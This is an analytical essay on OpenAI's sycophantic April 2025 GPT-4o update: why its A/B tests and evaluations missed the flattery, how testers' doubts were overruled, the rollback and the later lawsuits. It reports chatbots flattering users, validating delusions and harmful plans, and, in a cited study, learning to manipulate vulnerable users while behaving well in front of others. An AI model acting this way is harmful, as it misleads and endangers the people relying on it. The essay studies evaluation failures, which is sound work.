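OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a model reflects a user's mood or manner back at them. The company said this work was not yet part of the deployment process.

The best-documented example is a study by OpenAI's safety researchers and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 recruits use the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The findings appeared online in March 2025, a month before the update. The safety researchers thought of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to push for the change. Some colleagues thought the study was too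 small and not rigorously designed, and the suggestion lapsed for months.

The collaboration also produced classifiers, programs that label messages, for example by whether a reply validates the user's feelings. According to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, OpenAI and MIT made them public in March, but OpenAI called the work a first step and didn't commit to using them.

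Adler later ran some of these classifiers on the chats of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner. Over 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's replies showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90 percent affirmed that Brooks was unique, according to Futurism. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the over-validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

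Adler chose this conversation because it had gone badly wrong, so high scores are unsurprising. Without scores for ordinary conversations, it is also hard to know how often the classifiers flag harmless warmth. Even without knowing this, OpenAI could have sent the same prompts to HH and to the version then in use before the launch, run the classifiers on both sets of replies, and looked into any large increase.

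### What an A/B test counts

In its last automated check, OpenAI gave candidate models to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns. The candidate called HH did well on these measures. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

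User ratings can rise as sycophancy gets worse, because flattery makes people approve of the answer. They are a sensible test for many other faults, such as rambling or code that doesn't run, which annoy users and lower the ratings. OpenAI had also added thumbs data to the training rewards for this update, so a good thumbs score in the A/B test partly confirmed that the training had worked as intended, but was weak evidence that OpenAI had chosen the right target.

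Suppose, as an invented example, that the new model is slightly better in 95 percent of conversations, and approval in them rises from 70 to 72 percent. In the other 5 percent, the user has a bad idea or a false belief, and validating it is harmful. Approval in these conversations rises from 60 to 80 percent because the new model stops objecting.

| Conversations | Share | Approval, old model | Approval, new model | Contribution to the overall change |
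|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 70% | 72% | +1.9 points |
| Validation does harm | 5% | 60% | 80% | +1.0 point |
| All | 100% | 69.5% | 72.4% | +2.9 points |

The overall approval rate rises by 2.9 points, and one point of that gain is harm counted as benefit. The new model would win even if approval in ordinary conversations stayed at 70 percent, because the total would still rise from 69.5 to 70.5 percent.

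More data wouldn't help, because it would only make the company more certain of a misleading number. In this example, about 4,000 rated conversations with each model would be enough to detect the gain reliably, which is very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Splitting the results by type of conversation wouldn't be enough either, because the biggest improvement, 20 points, would appear in the conversations where the new model did harm. Someone would have to read the replies, or grade them by a standard other than the user's reaction, to know that approval is a bad sign there.

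Even then, the team would have to decide how much the harm matters, because an A/B test can't determine that. If it subtracted the extra approvals in the harmful conversations instead of adding them, the new model would still come out ahead by 0.9 points (1.9 minus 1.0). The result turns negative only if each of those approvals counts for more than 1.9 ordinary ones. Giving them that much weight seems easy to justify when the harm is someone giving up their medication.

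Naveed and Fain provide some evidence that user approval and accuracy can diverge. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of their four assistants. Another 198 people used an assistant for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first assistant as significantly less respectful and satisfying than the other three.

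But participants didn't rate the two sycophantic assistants significantly higher than the one without special instructions, which complicates the idea that more flattery always brings more approval. Relying on approval to detect sycophancy is still a problem, because the ratings didn't separate an assistant that was right 59.6 percent of the time under pressure from one that was right only 8.7 percent of the time. With only about 50 people per assistant in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed modest differences that a large A/B test would detect. The accuracy figures also come from separate tests, not the participants' own conversations.

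### Short windows and averages

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people in the A/B test liked HH, while OpenAI's most vocal users hated it right after the launch. The contrast may be partly because vocal users aren't typical. Time may also explain part of it, because a compliment that pleases at first can become irritating when repeated. Goldman enjoyed ChatGPT's praise for her outline before she began to doubt it, so a rating given in the first few minutes would have reflected only her enjoyment.

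Harm can take longer to appear than annoyance. Someone whose chatbot encourages them to leave a partner may be grateful that evening and regret the decision a month later, when no feedback is collected. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction weighed heavily.

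A longer test window would help more with flattery that people tire of than with flattery that keeps them coming back. The rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, and HH scored well on daily return. A company spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI pays attention to returning users because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but people also return to things they depend on. The study with MIT found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more, but OpenAI still couldn't take a rise in use as proof that users were better off.

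Averaging over all users hides problems that affect only some of them. In Anthropic figures that Willison quotes, 9 percent of all the conversations examined were sycophantic, compared with 38 percent of those about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. A team that saw only the overall figure would underestimate the problem in the conversations where people may be most exposed to bad advice.

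Training can also create this kind of unevenness. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. With a model like that, an A/B test could show satisfied users throughout, and staff who read a random sample of conversations would mostly see good behavior. The April update was much less selective. It flattered reporters and pranksters too, which is probably one reason the public noticed so fast.

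### Whether a suitable test existed

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was still developing a sycophancy evaluation. Some AI experts were astounded that the company didn't already have one, since Anthropic had one in 2022.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of research on deceptive AI, describes Anthropic's test. The researchers gave a model a short biography of a user and then asked it a political question. Models tended to give the opinion expected of someone with that background, so a model talking to a Democrat was more likely to support gun control. Other versions used questions about philosophy and language research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's presumed or stated view.

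The test also took little effort to run. In August 2023, a blogger tried the language-research questions on several OpenAI models and published the results as *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*. The averages settled within 400 samples, so the blogger didn't run the rest of the dataset. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, was much more sycophantic than text-davinci-001, a difference that a release team would want to know about. In the comments, someone whom another reader identified as an OpenAI employee reported a result from 1,000 samples for the base version of GPT-4.

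OpenAI therefore had access to a public test that could distinguish between two of its own models, and cost can't explain why it didn't use one. Mowshowitz calls sycophancy one of the most likely ways for a model to fail and "not that hard to make a test for". Adler agrees that OpenAI should have had tests, but he also asks the harder question of what they would have shown.

The best defense of OpenAI is that existing sycophancy tests didn't measure the worst behavior seen in April, which was emotional validation, sometimes over many messages. Anthropic's evaluation covered agreement with opinions, and much of the other early work covered factual answers that change when a user objects. A low score on one kind of sycophancy also doesn't guarantee a low score on another. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 openly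 available models at different stages of training. Every base model tended to defer to a claim in the prompt, but dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every post-trained model.

Researchers had already tested for sycophancy beyond facts and opinions. Naveed and Fain describe a set of tests that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. In one, the model comments on the same piece of work several times, while the user claims to like it, to dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it. The model counts as sycophantic if its feedback is more positive when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. This is close to Goldman's experience with her outline, but the test could have missed the problem in the April update because it only measures differences in feedback. A model that called every outline "amazing",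 whoever wrote it, would not count as sycophantic. To catch this, OpenAI would have had to check how positive the comments were in absolute terms, or whether they mentioned known weaknesses.

Long conversations are harder to test. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own evaluations on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic used an automated tester to hold about 1,000 conversations of 32 messages each and another 250 of 80 messages. When a simulated user described what seemed to be delusions, the model generally pushed back at first and suggested seeking help, but became encouraging after the user ignored this advice for a few turns. A test that ended after the first reply would have missed this change.

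This happened with every model in the exercise and was especially common with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's models still did this even though the company had had a sycophancy test for about three years, so having a test for one form of sycophancy evidently doesn't prevent the others.

Test results can also depend on where a developer runs the test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the same models in the ordinary ChatGPT interface and through the API, a direct connection for software that researchers usually use for automated tests. Across 56 conversations of 20 turns each, the results differed greatly between the two. OpenAI would have needed to test HH inside ChatGPT, with the product's system prompt and memory in place, to learn how it would behave with users.

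These are good reasons to doubt that the tests available in April 2025 would have caught every harm. But they only partly excuse OpenAI, because the most widely shared failures (the cereal cafe, the toaster and the radio signals) each took a single message. OpenAI could have written a few dozen prompts like these without a new method, and having someone read the answers would probably have exposed the problem.

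The opinion tests might also have given a warning. In Naveed and Fain's study, the accuracy-first assistant agreed with the user's stated view on 54.8 percent of the language-research questions, compared with 71.7 percent for the assistant without special instructions and 89.5 percent for the most sycophantic one. A general push toward pleasing users can therefore show up in a test that contains no praise or emotional support. The comparison is imperfect because the study used explicit instructions to change how often the assistants agreed, while HH acquired its tendency in training.

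A sycophancy test would also have needed a suitable baseline. The natural choice was GG, the version already in ChatGPT, but Altman said the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. A comparison with GG would have shown only how much more sycophantic the new version, HH, was, and OpenAI might have judged that increase acceptable.

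## The testers' unease and the decision to launch

No automated check could have rejected the April update for flattery, but some people at OpenAI who tried the model by hand before its release had doubts about it. OpenAI says its internal experts spend significant time talking with every new model before launch. It informally calls this "vibe checks" and relies on it to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss.

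The testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec thoroughly. They check whether the replies feel helpful and respectful, and whether they fit the Spec's values. Their job covers flattery, which the Spec has a rule against. But they also rely on what OpenAI calls "judgment and taste", and the company describes no score that a model must reach.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check. Over the years, the team had helped turn a stiff, cautious chatbot into a warm and empathetic one. Its members had no general dislike of warmth, so their complaint about HH is harder to dismiss. They may also have grown used to some flattery. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports whether they had objected to GG, which, according to Altman, was already too sycophantic.

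OpenAI called only its safety evaluations "blocking" and described no procedure for handling an objection from the testers. The testers could advise against a launch, but whoever made the decision could overrule them.

### How HH became the favorite

The engineers wanted a version that was better at science, coding and less tangible traits such as intuition, and HH was the favorite in the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the vibe check after this test. If that is right, acting on the testers' objection meant giving up a model that had already won the A/B test. If the testers had tried all the finalists before it, OpenAI could easily have dropped HH and tested the others.

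Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used the chatbot. He called this "controversial at the time", because researchers had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, return rates had become an important measure.

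Turley defended a version of this measure on OpenAI's podcast in July 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). He said that OpenAI doesn't optimize for time spent, because a better product often helps people finish sooner, but that it does care about long-term retention. He considered a user's return after three months a clear sign that the company had done something right. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't support choosing HH for its daily return rate. GG had come out only about a month before HH, so OpenAI almost certainly couldn't have followed HH's test users for three months.

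GPT-4o's earlier success gave the company another reason to trust its users' reactions. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal article, cites people involved in training the model. They said researchers had collected users' choices between millions of pairs of answers and used them to train updates. People inside OpenAI credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. These sources were describing GPT-4o in general. Their account helps explain why OpenAI trusted good user results, but it doesn't show that anyone launched HH to increase usage.

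### Two accounts of the objection

OpenAI's May 2 post and the New York Times investigation agree on the outline of the decision but differ mainly on how clearly the testers had identified the problem.

| Question | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did test users like the model? | Yes | Yes, and they came back to it more often (four employees) |
| Did the testers have doubts? | Some said that it "felt" slightly off | The team said that it felt off (one member of the team) |
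| What bothered them? | Some were more concerned about tone and style, and sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" | It was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy (three employees, for the channel) |
| Why did OpenAI launch it? | Users who tried it had responded well | Performance metrics outweighed the vibe check |
| Who made the decision? | "We" | Not reported |

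OpenAI admitted against its own interest that testers had raised doubts, that it knew about them when it decided, and that it launched the model because users liked it, so these points are well established. It has since called the decision "the wrong call". The Times relies on unnamed employees for the higher return rate and the Slack channel, but several people confirmed each detail. Its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others who feared for their jobs. The Times attributes the team's verdict that HH felt off to a single member, though OpenAI's post supports it in milder terms.

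OpenAI and the employees both had reasons to slant their accounts. OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing launch a week after it happened, and it looks better if nobody had identified the fault in advance. The employees spoke to reporters after the fault had become widely known, when anyone who had worked on the model's behavior would benefit from having identified it before the launch. People can also sincerely remember a vague worry as more precise than it was once they know what caused it.

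Both accounts can still be true. A complaint that a model validates people with over-the-top language is about both tone and sycophancy. A tester could have reported a style problem while colleagues called the same replies sycophantic on Slack, without anyone using that word in the test results. OpenAI denied only that its hands-on testing had explicitly flagged sycophancy. It acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Slack channel may have been part of that discussion. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel before they describe the release, but they don't say when the team created it.

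The accounts would conflict if a written test report had called HH sycophantic before April 25. No such report is public, but investigators may be able to find out whether one exists. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* describes a June 2026 demand for records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and on ChatGPT's sycophancy. Dated messages from the Slack channel would answer much of the question.

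Later retellings have made the dispute sound more clear-cut. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes the Times investigation, says that Model Behavior "warned against the release" and that management approved it to prioritize engagement metrics. The Times reports that the team disliked the model, but not that the team recommended holding it back, and doesn't identify who approved the launch. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 go further, alleging that ChatGPT is designed to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage people to trust it. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that the allegations have not been proven in court. A company that overrules uneasy testers because users were happy has weighed the evidence badly, but it may not have wanted a flattering product.

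### Weighing the testers against the users

OpenAI described its choice as whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". But a few testers' impressions can outweigh a large body of data, because evidence should count according to how much more likely it is when the model is sycophantic than when it is sound.

In this invented example, 5 percent of updates are seriously sycophantic. Sound updates get good A/B results 90 percent of the time, and sycophantic ones still get them 80 percent of the time because people tend to like flattery. Testers feel uneasy about 15 percent of sound updates and 60 percent of sycophantic ones. Out of 1,000 updates, the numbers would be as follows:

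| Updates | Sycophantic | Sound | Share sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| With good A/B results | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| With good A/B results and uneasy testers | 24 | 128 | 16% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It multiplies the starting odds by one ratio for each piece of evidence:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.80}{0.90}\times\frac{0.60}{0.15}\approx 0.187,$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 16 percent. The good A/B result multiplies the odds by 0.89 and hardly changes them, while the testers' unease multiplies them by 4. Almost all of the increase from 5 to 16 percent therefore comes from the testers. If flattery helped a candidate win the A/B test, so that 95 percent of sycophantic updates did well in it, the result would be 18 percent, which is not much different.

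The update is still probably sound, so holding it back would usually be unnecessary. If OpenAI held back every update in the last row, it would prevent 24 bad launches and cause 128 needless delays. That would still be worthwhile if a bad launch did more than 128/24, or about 5.3, times as much harm as a needless delay. If OpenAI had good A/B results and had not heard from the testers, the threshold would be about 21.

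OpenAI's leaders tend to think a bad launch does fairly little harm. On the OpenAI podcast, Chen said that the company always feels what it loses by missing out on users' feedback and that "if you need to revert something, that's fine". Turley compared model releases to software, which a company updates often and pulls back when something doesn't work, so each release matters less. They were describing a general approach, not the April decision, but someone with that view could put the ratio below 5.3 and launch.

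The ratio also depends on whose harm counts. A delay mostly hurts the company, along with users who would have benefited from better science or coding answers. The worst harm from a sycophantic update falls on users, and restoring the old model doesn't undo what someone has already done on the update's advice. For a product with 500 million weekly users, a ratio well above 5.3 seems easy to defend, so on these figures OpenAI should have waited.

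The result depends heavily on how often the testers raise false alarms. If they felt uneasy about 40 percent of sound updates, the chance of serious sycophancy would be less than 7 percent and the break-even ratio would rise to about 14. The calculation also assumes that, for a given kind of update, the testers' unease doesn't depend on how the A/B test turned out. That might not hold if the testers knew users loved HH and toned down their objections.

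### What a hunch needs before it can block a launch

Willison (2025) argues in *2nd May 2025* that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz proposes giving the testers a veto. If they collectively felt that something was off, anyone who wanted to launch would have to persuade them first. He argues that the company must at least find out why the model feels wrong, after which it might reasonably decide to launch anyway.

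A company has good reasons not to let every hunch stop a release. An engineer who hears that a model feels "slightly off" doesn't know what to fix or how to check that the problem is gone. People who have spent months with one version may also find any change of personality odd at first. Even with the fairly reliable testers in the example, more than five out of six objections to updates with good A/B results would be false alarms.

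Chen recalled on the podcast that the night before ChatGPT's first release in 2022, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked it ten hard questions and found only about five of the answers acceptable. OpenAI had to decide whether to launch at all. It did, and the product became an enormous success. Chen concluded that people who build models get used to their abilities and find it hard to see them as a newcomer would. Turley took it as a reminder of how wrong everyone is about AI. But Sutskever was judging whether the model was good enough to be useful, which users can discover for themselves, and they are much worse at noticing when a model is pleasing them against their own interests.

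The April case is also a biased sample. The public knows about the testers' doubts because the launch failed and OpenAI wrote a post-mortem. Companies rarely publish one for a launch that goes well, so testers may have had similar doubts about several updates that caused no trouble, without the public hearing about it. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers objected and turned out to be right, so nobody outside the company can replace the 15 and 60 percent in the example with real figures.

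Most of these objections are about vague, unrecorded hunches, and a few changes to the procedure would deal with them. Before seeing the A/B results, testers could write down predictions that someone can check, such as "This version will praise a weak business plan without mentioning its main flaw, and will do so more often than the current one." Giving testers the old and new models without labels would help show whether they were reacting to the replies or just to knowing that something had changed.

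A team could then test the prediction directly. Suppose staff run a few dozen suitable prompts through both models, and this test catches 80 percent of sycophantic updates but wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. Of the 152 updates that made testers uneasy in the example, it would flag about 32, of which 19 would be sycophantic. The chance that an update was seriously sycophantic would rise from 16 to 60 percent if the test flagged it and fall to 4 percent if it didn't. All 152 updates would have to wait for the test, which might take a day or two. Only about 13 sound updates would be delayed longer, instead of 128, but about five sycophantic updates would get through. OpenAI described its April choice as one between launching and withholding the update, but a short delay for a test like this would have been a third option.

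A named person also has to make the final decision. OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch", and no public account identifies who weighed the testers' doubts against the users' enthusiasm. A named decision-maker who overrules the testers could be required to write down why, and what early reports from users would prove the testers right. This wouldn't prevent every bad decision, but it would make it harder to dismiss an objection just because it wasn't quantified.

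OpenAI released only five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, so judging the testers by launches alone would take years. Staff can more quickly check predictions about how a model will reply, because they can use every candidate, including those the company never releases.

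## How the update was noticed and withdrawn, and what stayed in place

OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update, but the company launched it because users in its A/B test liked it. Once everyone had it, other users complained so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout finishes, and Altman announces the update on X |
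| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | OpenAI monitors early use while complaints spread |
| Late Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI changes the system prompt |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users are back on the earlier version, with paying users to follow, and OpenAI publishes its first post-mortem |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its second post-mortem |

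In the April 25 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI promised better use of memory, stronger problem-solving in science and math, and "subtle changes" to the way the model responds. OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that it had included too little information in the notes.

Users noticed the flattery, which they could easily test for and show in a screenshot without explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, people on X and Reddit began baiting the chatbot with absurd questions. One user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realized. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that when another user complained about the flattery,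 the model answered that calling it out was a sign of unusual self-awareness.

OpenAI says it also watched "internal signals" over the weekend, but doesn't say what they were or whether any pointed to sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Altman had conceded by April 26 that the model "glazes too much" (slang for heavy praise). The first fix came late the next day. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that its own monitoring found the fault before the public did.

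### Changing the prompt and restoring the model

OpenAI changed the system prompt first because it could do so throughout ChatGPT without deploying a different model. Replacing the model took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Altman wrote on April 29 that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day (post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025).

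People disagreed about how much a prompt could achieve. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that fine-tuning a model to be sycophantic embeds the behavior in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so nobody can simply switch it off. He was right that the tendency is in the weights, but instructions can still change behavior a great deal. Naveed and Fain used them to make four very different assistants from one model.

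Relying on a prompt is risky because the model has to apply it correctly in every conversation, even when its training and the user's latest message push it the other way. A model could follow the new prompt's warning against flattery by dropping the compliments and still go along with a user's plan to stop taking medication. OpenAI claimed only that the new prompt would quickly mitigate much of the harm.

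A prompt change also affects only the product that uses the prompt. The Decoder noted that the chatgpt-4o-latest option in OpenAI's API always pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so any who got the update this way would have missed Sunday's fix.

Restoring an earlier model removes all the effects of the new training, wanted or not, so OpenAI lost the update's improvements in memory and problem-solving along with the extra flattery. All the faults of the earlier version also returned.

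### The version that came back

OpenAI never named the restored version, calling it "an earlier version with more balanced behavior" on April 29 and "the previous GPT‑4o version" on May 2. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, released in late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024, but gives no source.

The evidence strongly suggests that the rollback restored the March 27 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI listed updates to the model on November 20, January 29, March 27 and April 25, and wrote in its April 29 entry that it had "reverted the most recent update". Undoing only the April 25 update would restore the March 27 version, whereas returning to the November version would have undone three updates. It would also have moved the model's training data cutoff from June 2024 back to November 2023, a loss of seven months that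 any user could have detected by asking about events from that period.

The newsletter's mistake may have an innocent explanation. At release, OpenAI offered the March version to developers only as chatgpt-4o-latest and said a version with a date in its name would follow in the coming weeks. A writer looking for the last version before April with a date in its name could easily have chosen the one from November.

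OpenAI already knew that the version it restored, GG, was too agreeable. Altman's criticism of "the last couple of" updates, which covered GG, had appeared by April 28, the day the rollback began. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI went no further back because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose.

That was a reasonable choice for an emergency. GG had been running for a month, so OpenAI knew how it behaved at full scale, and an older version might have had its own problems. But the emergency was over by the end of April. Although Altman had promised further fixes to the model's personality, the release notes list no new version of GPT-4o between then and August 7, when GPT-5 replaced it. The only GPT-4o entry in that period is a May 12 change to its system instructions so that it would call the image generator when users wanted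 a picture.

If the notes are complete, GG was ChatGPT's default model for about 29 days before the April update and 100 days after it. HH, the withdrawn version, lasted four or five days. Most people who talked to a sycophantic ChatGPT in the spring and summer of 2025 were therefore talking to GG, the version OpenAI restored.

The problem may have begun before GG, the version released on March 27. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Unless the emails all arrived in the last days of the month, an earlier version prompted some of them.

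### Checks on the restored model

After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea as a metaphor but said that no evidence supported any human being a literal deity. The answer was sensible, but it couldn't show whether the rollback had changed anything. For that, CNN would have needed the withdrawn version's answer to the same question, and preferably both versions' answers to many questions on which they were likely to differ.

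On May 8, Adler was still asking whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed". He feared that preventing such behavior might be much harder than the world could currently manage. OpenAI could have answered part of his question by running GG, HH and the January version on the same prompts and publishing the results, but neither of its post-mortems includes this comparison.

Outside researchers compared GPT-4o with other companies' models on a benchmark called Elephant. According to EMARKETER, the benchmark uses requests for personal advice to test for five subtle forms of flattery, including emotional validation, moral endorsement and acceptance of a user's biased assumptions. GPT-4o was the most sycophantic model tested and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the least. The comparison also included Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several Llama and Mistral models. EMARKETER doesn't specify which version of GPT-4o the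 researchers tested. The ranking supports the view that the model had a lasting tendency to flatter, but it can't show what the rollback achieved.

Later comparisons with GPT-5 also suggest that the restored model could have been better. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 gave advice suited to a particular condition rather than a generic recommendation to contact a crisis line. But GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns over long conversations.

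### Protest, return and retirement

OpenAI first tried to remove GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. In its release notes, the company presented GPT-5 as a simplification, a single system that would switch automatically between ways of answering. According to The Decoder, the attempt followed public reports of psychotic episodes among users.

The loss of GPT-4o became the biggest complaint in a Reddit question-and-answer thread with OpenAI's staff, according to *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), published the next day. Some users told the company that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Within a week, OpenAI restored GPT-4o, first behind a setting for older models and then, according to VentureBeat, in the ordinary menu for all paying subscribers. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, in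 a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025).

In April, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained about its flattery, and in August it reversed its withdrawal of GPT-4o after users protested. The August complaints probably came from different users who had grown attached to the model, since people who found the April version ridiculous had little reason to defend it. During a livestream in October, when questions about GPT-4o far outnumbered all others, Altman said that some users really loved the model and that it was also "causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

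On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Fifteen days was short notice for people who had built relationships with the model. OpenAI's stated reason was declining traffic, as only 0.1 percent of users still chatted with GPT-4o each day. More users than that wanted it, but free users had been unable to choose it since August. The Decoder calculated that even 0.1 percent could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

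The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives another reason. OpenAI officials said in internal meetings they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. The two explanations can both be true, because a company can more easily drop a product it worries about when fewer people are using it.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide one night in April and called getting rid of it "evil". The retirement covered only ChatGPT. OpenAI made no change to the API at the time, so developers could keep building products with GPT-4o.

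### The lawsuits and the question of cause

By then OpenAI also faced a growing number of lawsuits over GPT-4o. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, and seven more cases followed on November 6. In the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination of these and four later cases, twelve in all. Press reports counted 13, probably because they included a case the judge left out for lack of proof that the plaintiff had given proper notice.

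Coordination means one judge manages the preparation of the cases, so lawyers don't question the same witnesses repeatedly. It doesn't merge the cases into a single trial or decide that any claim is true. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, who by then were also suing Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

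Other cases are proceeding separately. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his belief that she was spying on him. The executor of her estate sued in state court, and a representative of his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI argued that the federal case should not proceed alongside the state case, but Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths. Eight states also filed separate suits against OpenAI in October 2026, though Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in their complaints.

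None of this can simply be attributed to the April update. In their request for coordination, the plaintiffs wrote that the first eight cases all involved GPT-4o, harms that arose in or after April 2025, and "the same version of that product". But the name GPT-4o covered several versions, and HH was live for only a few days of that period. Adam Raine began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before OpenAI released HH. Soelberg and his mother died more than three months after OpenAI withdrew it. To blame HH, a plaintiff would have to show that the damaging conversations took place between about April 24 and 29, and that GG would have answered differently.

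It is also hard to prove that GPT-4o in general caused these harms. "It is not that easy to prove that," John Wihbey of Northeastern University says of such claims in Homeland Security Newswire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*. OpenAI denies responsibility in the Raine case and attributes any harm to Adam's misuse of the product, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested that Adam call a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family and finally gave him instructions for tying a noose. Such exchanges are strong evidence that the model behaved badly, but the transcripts alone can't show whether Adam would have lived if it had behaved well.

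Counts of cases don't settle it either. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to the hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, by far the most popular chatbot. The plaintiffs themselves cite a March 2025 report that about 72 percent of chatbot users had used ChatGPT. GPT-4o would therefore have featured in most of the cases even if it had been no more harmful than its rivals. People who are already unwell may also turn to chatbots more often.

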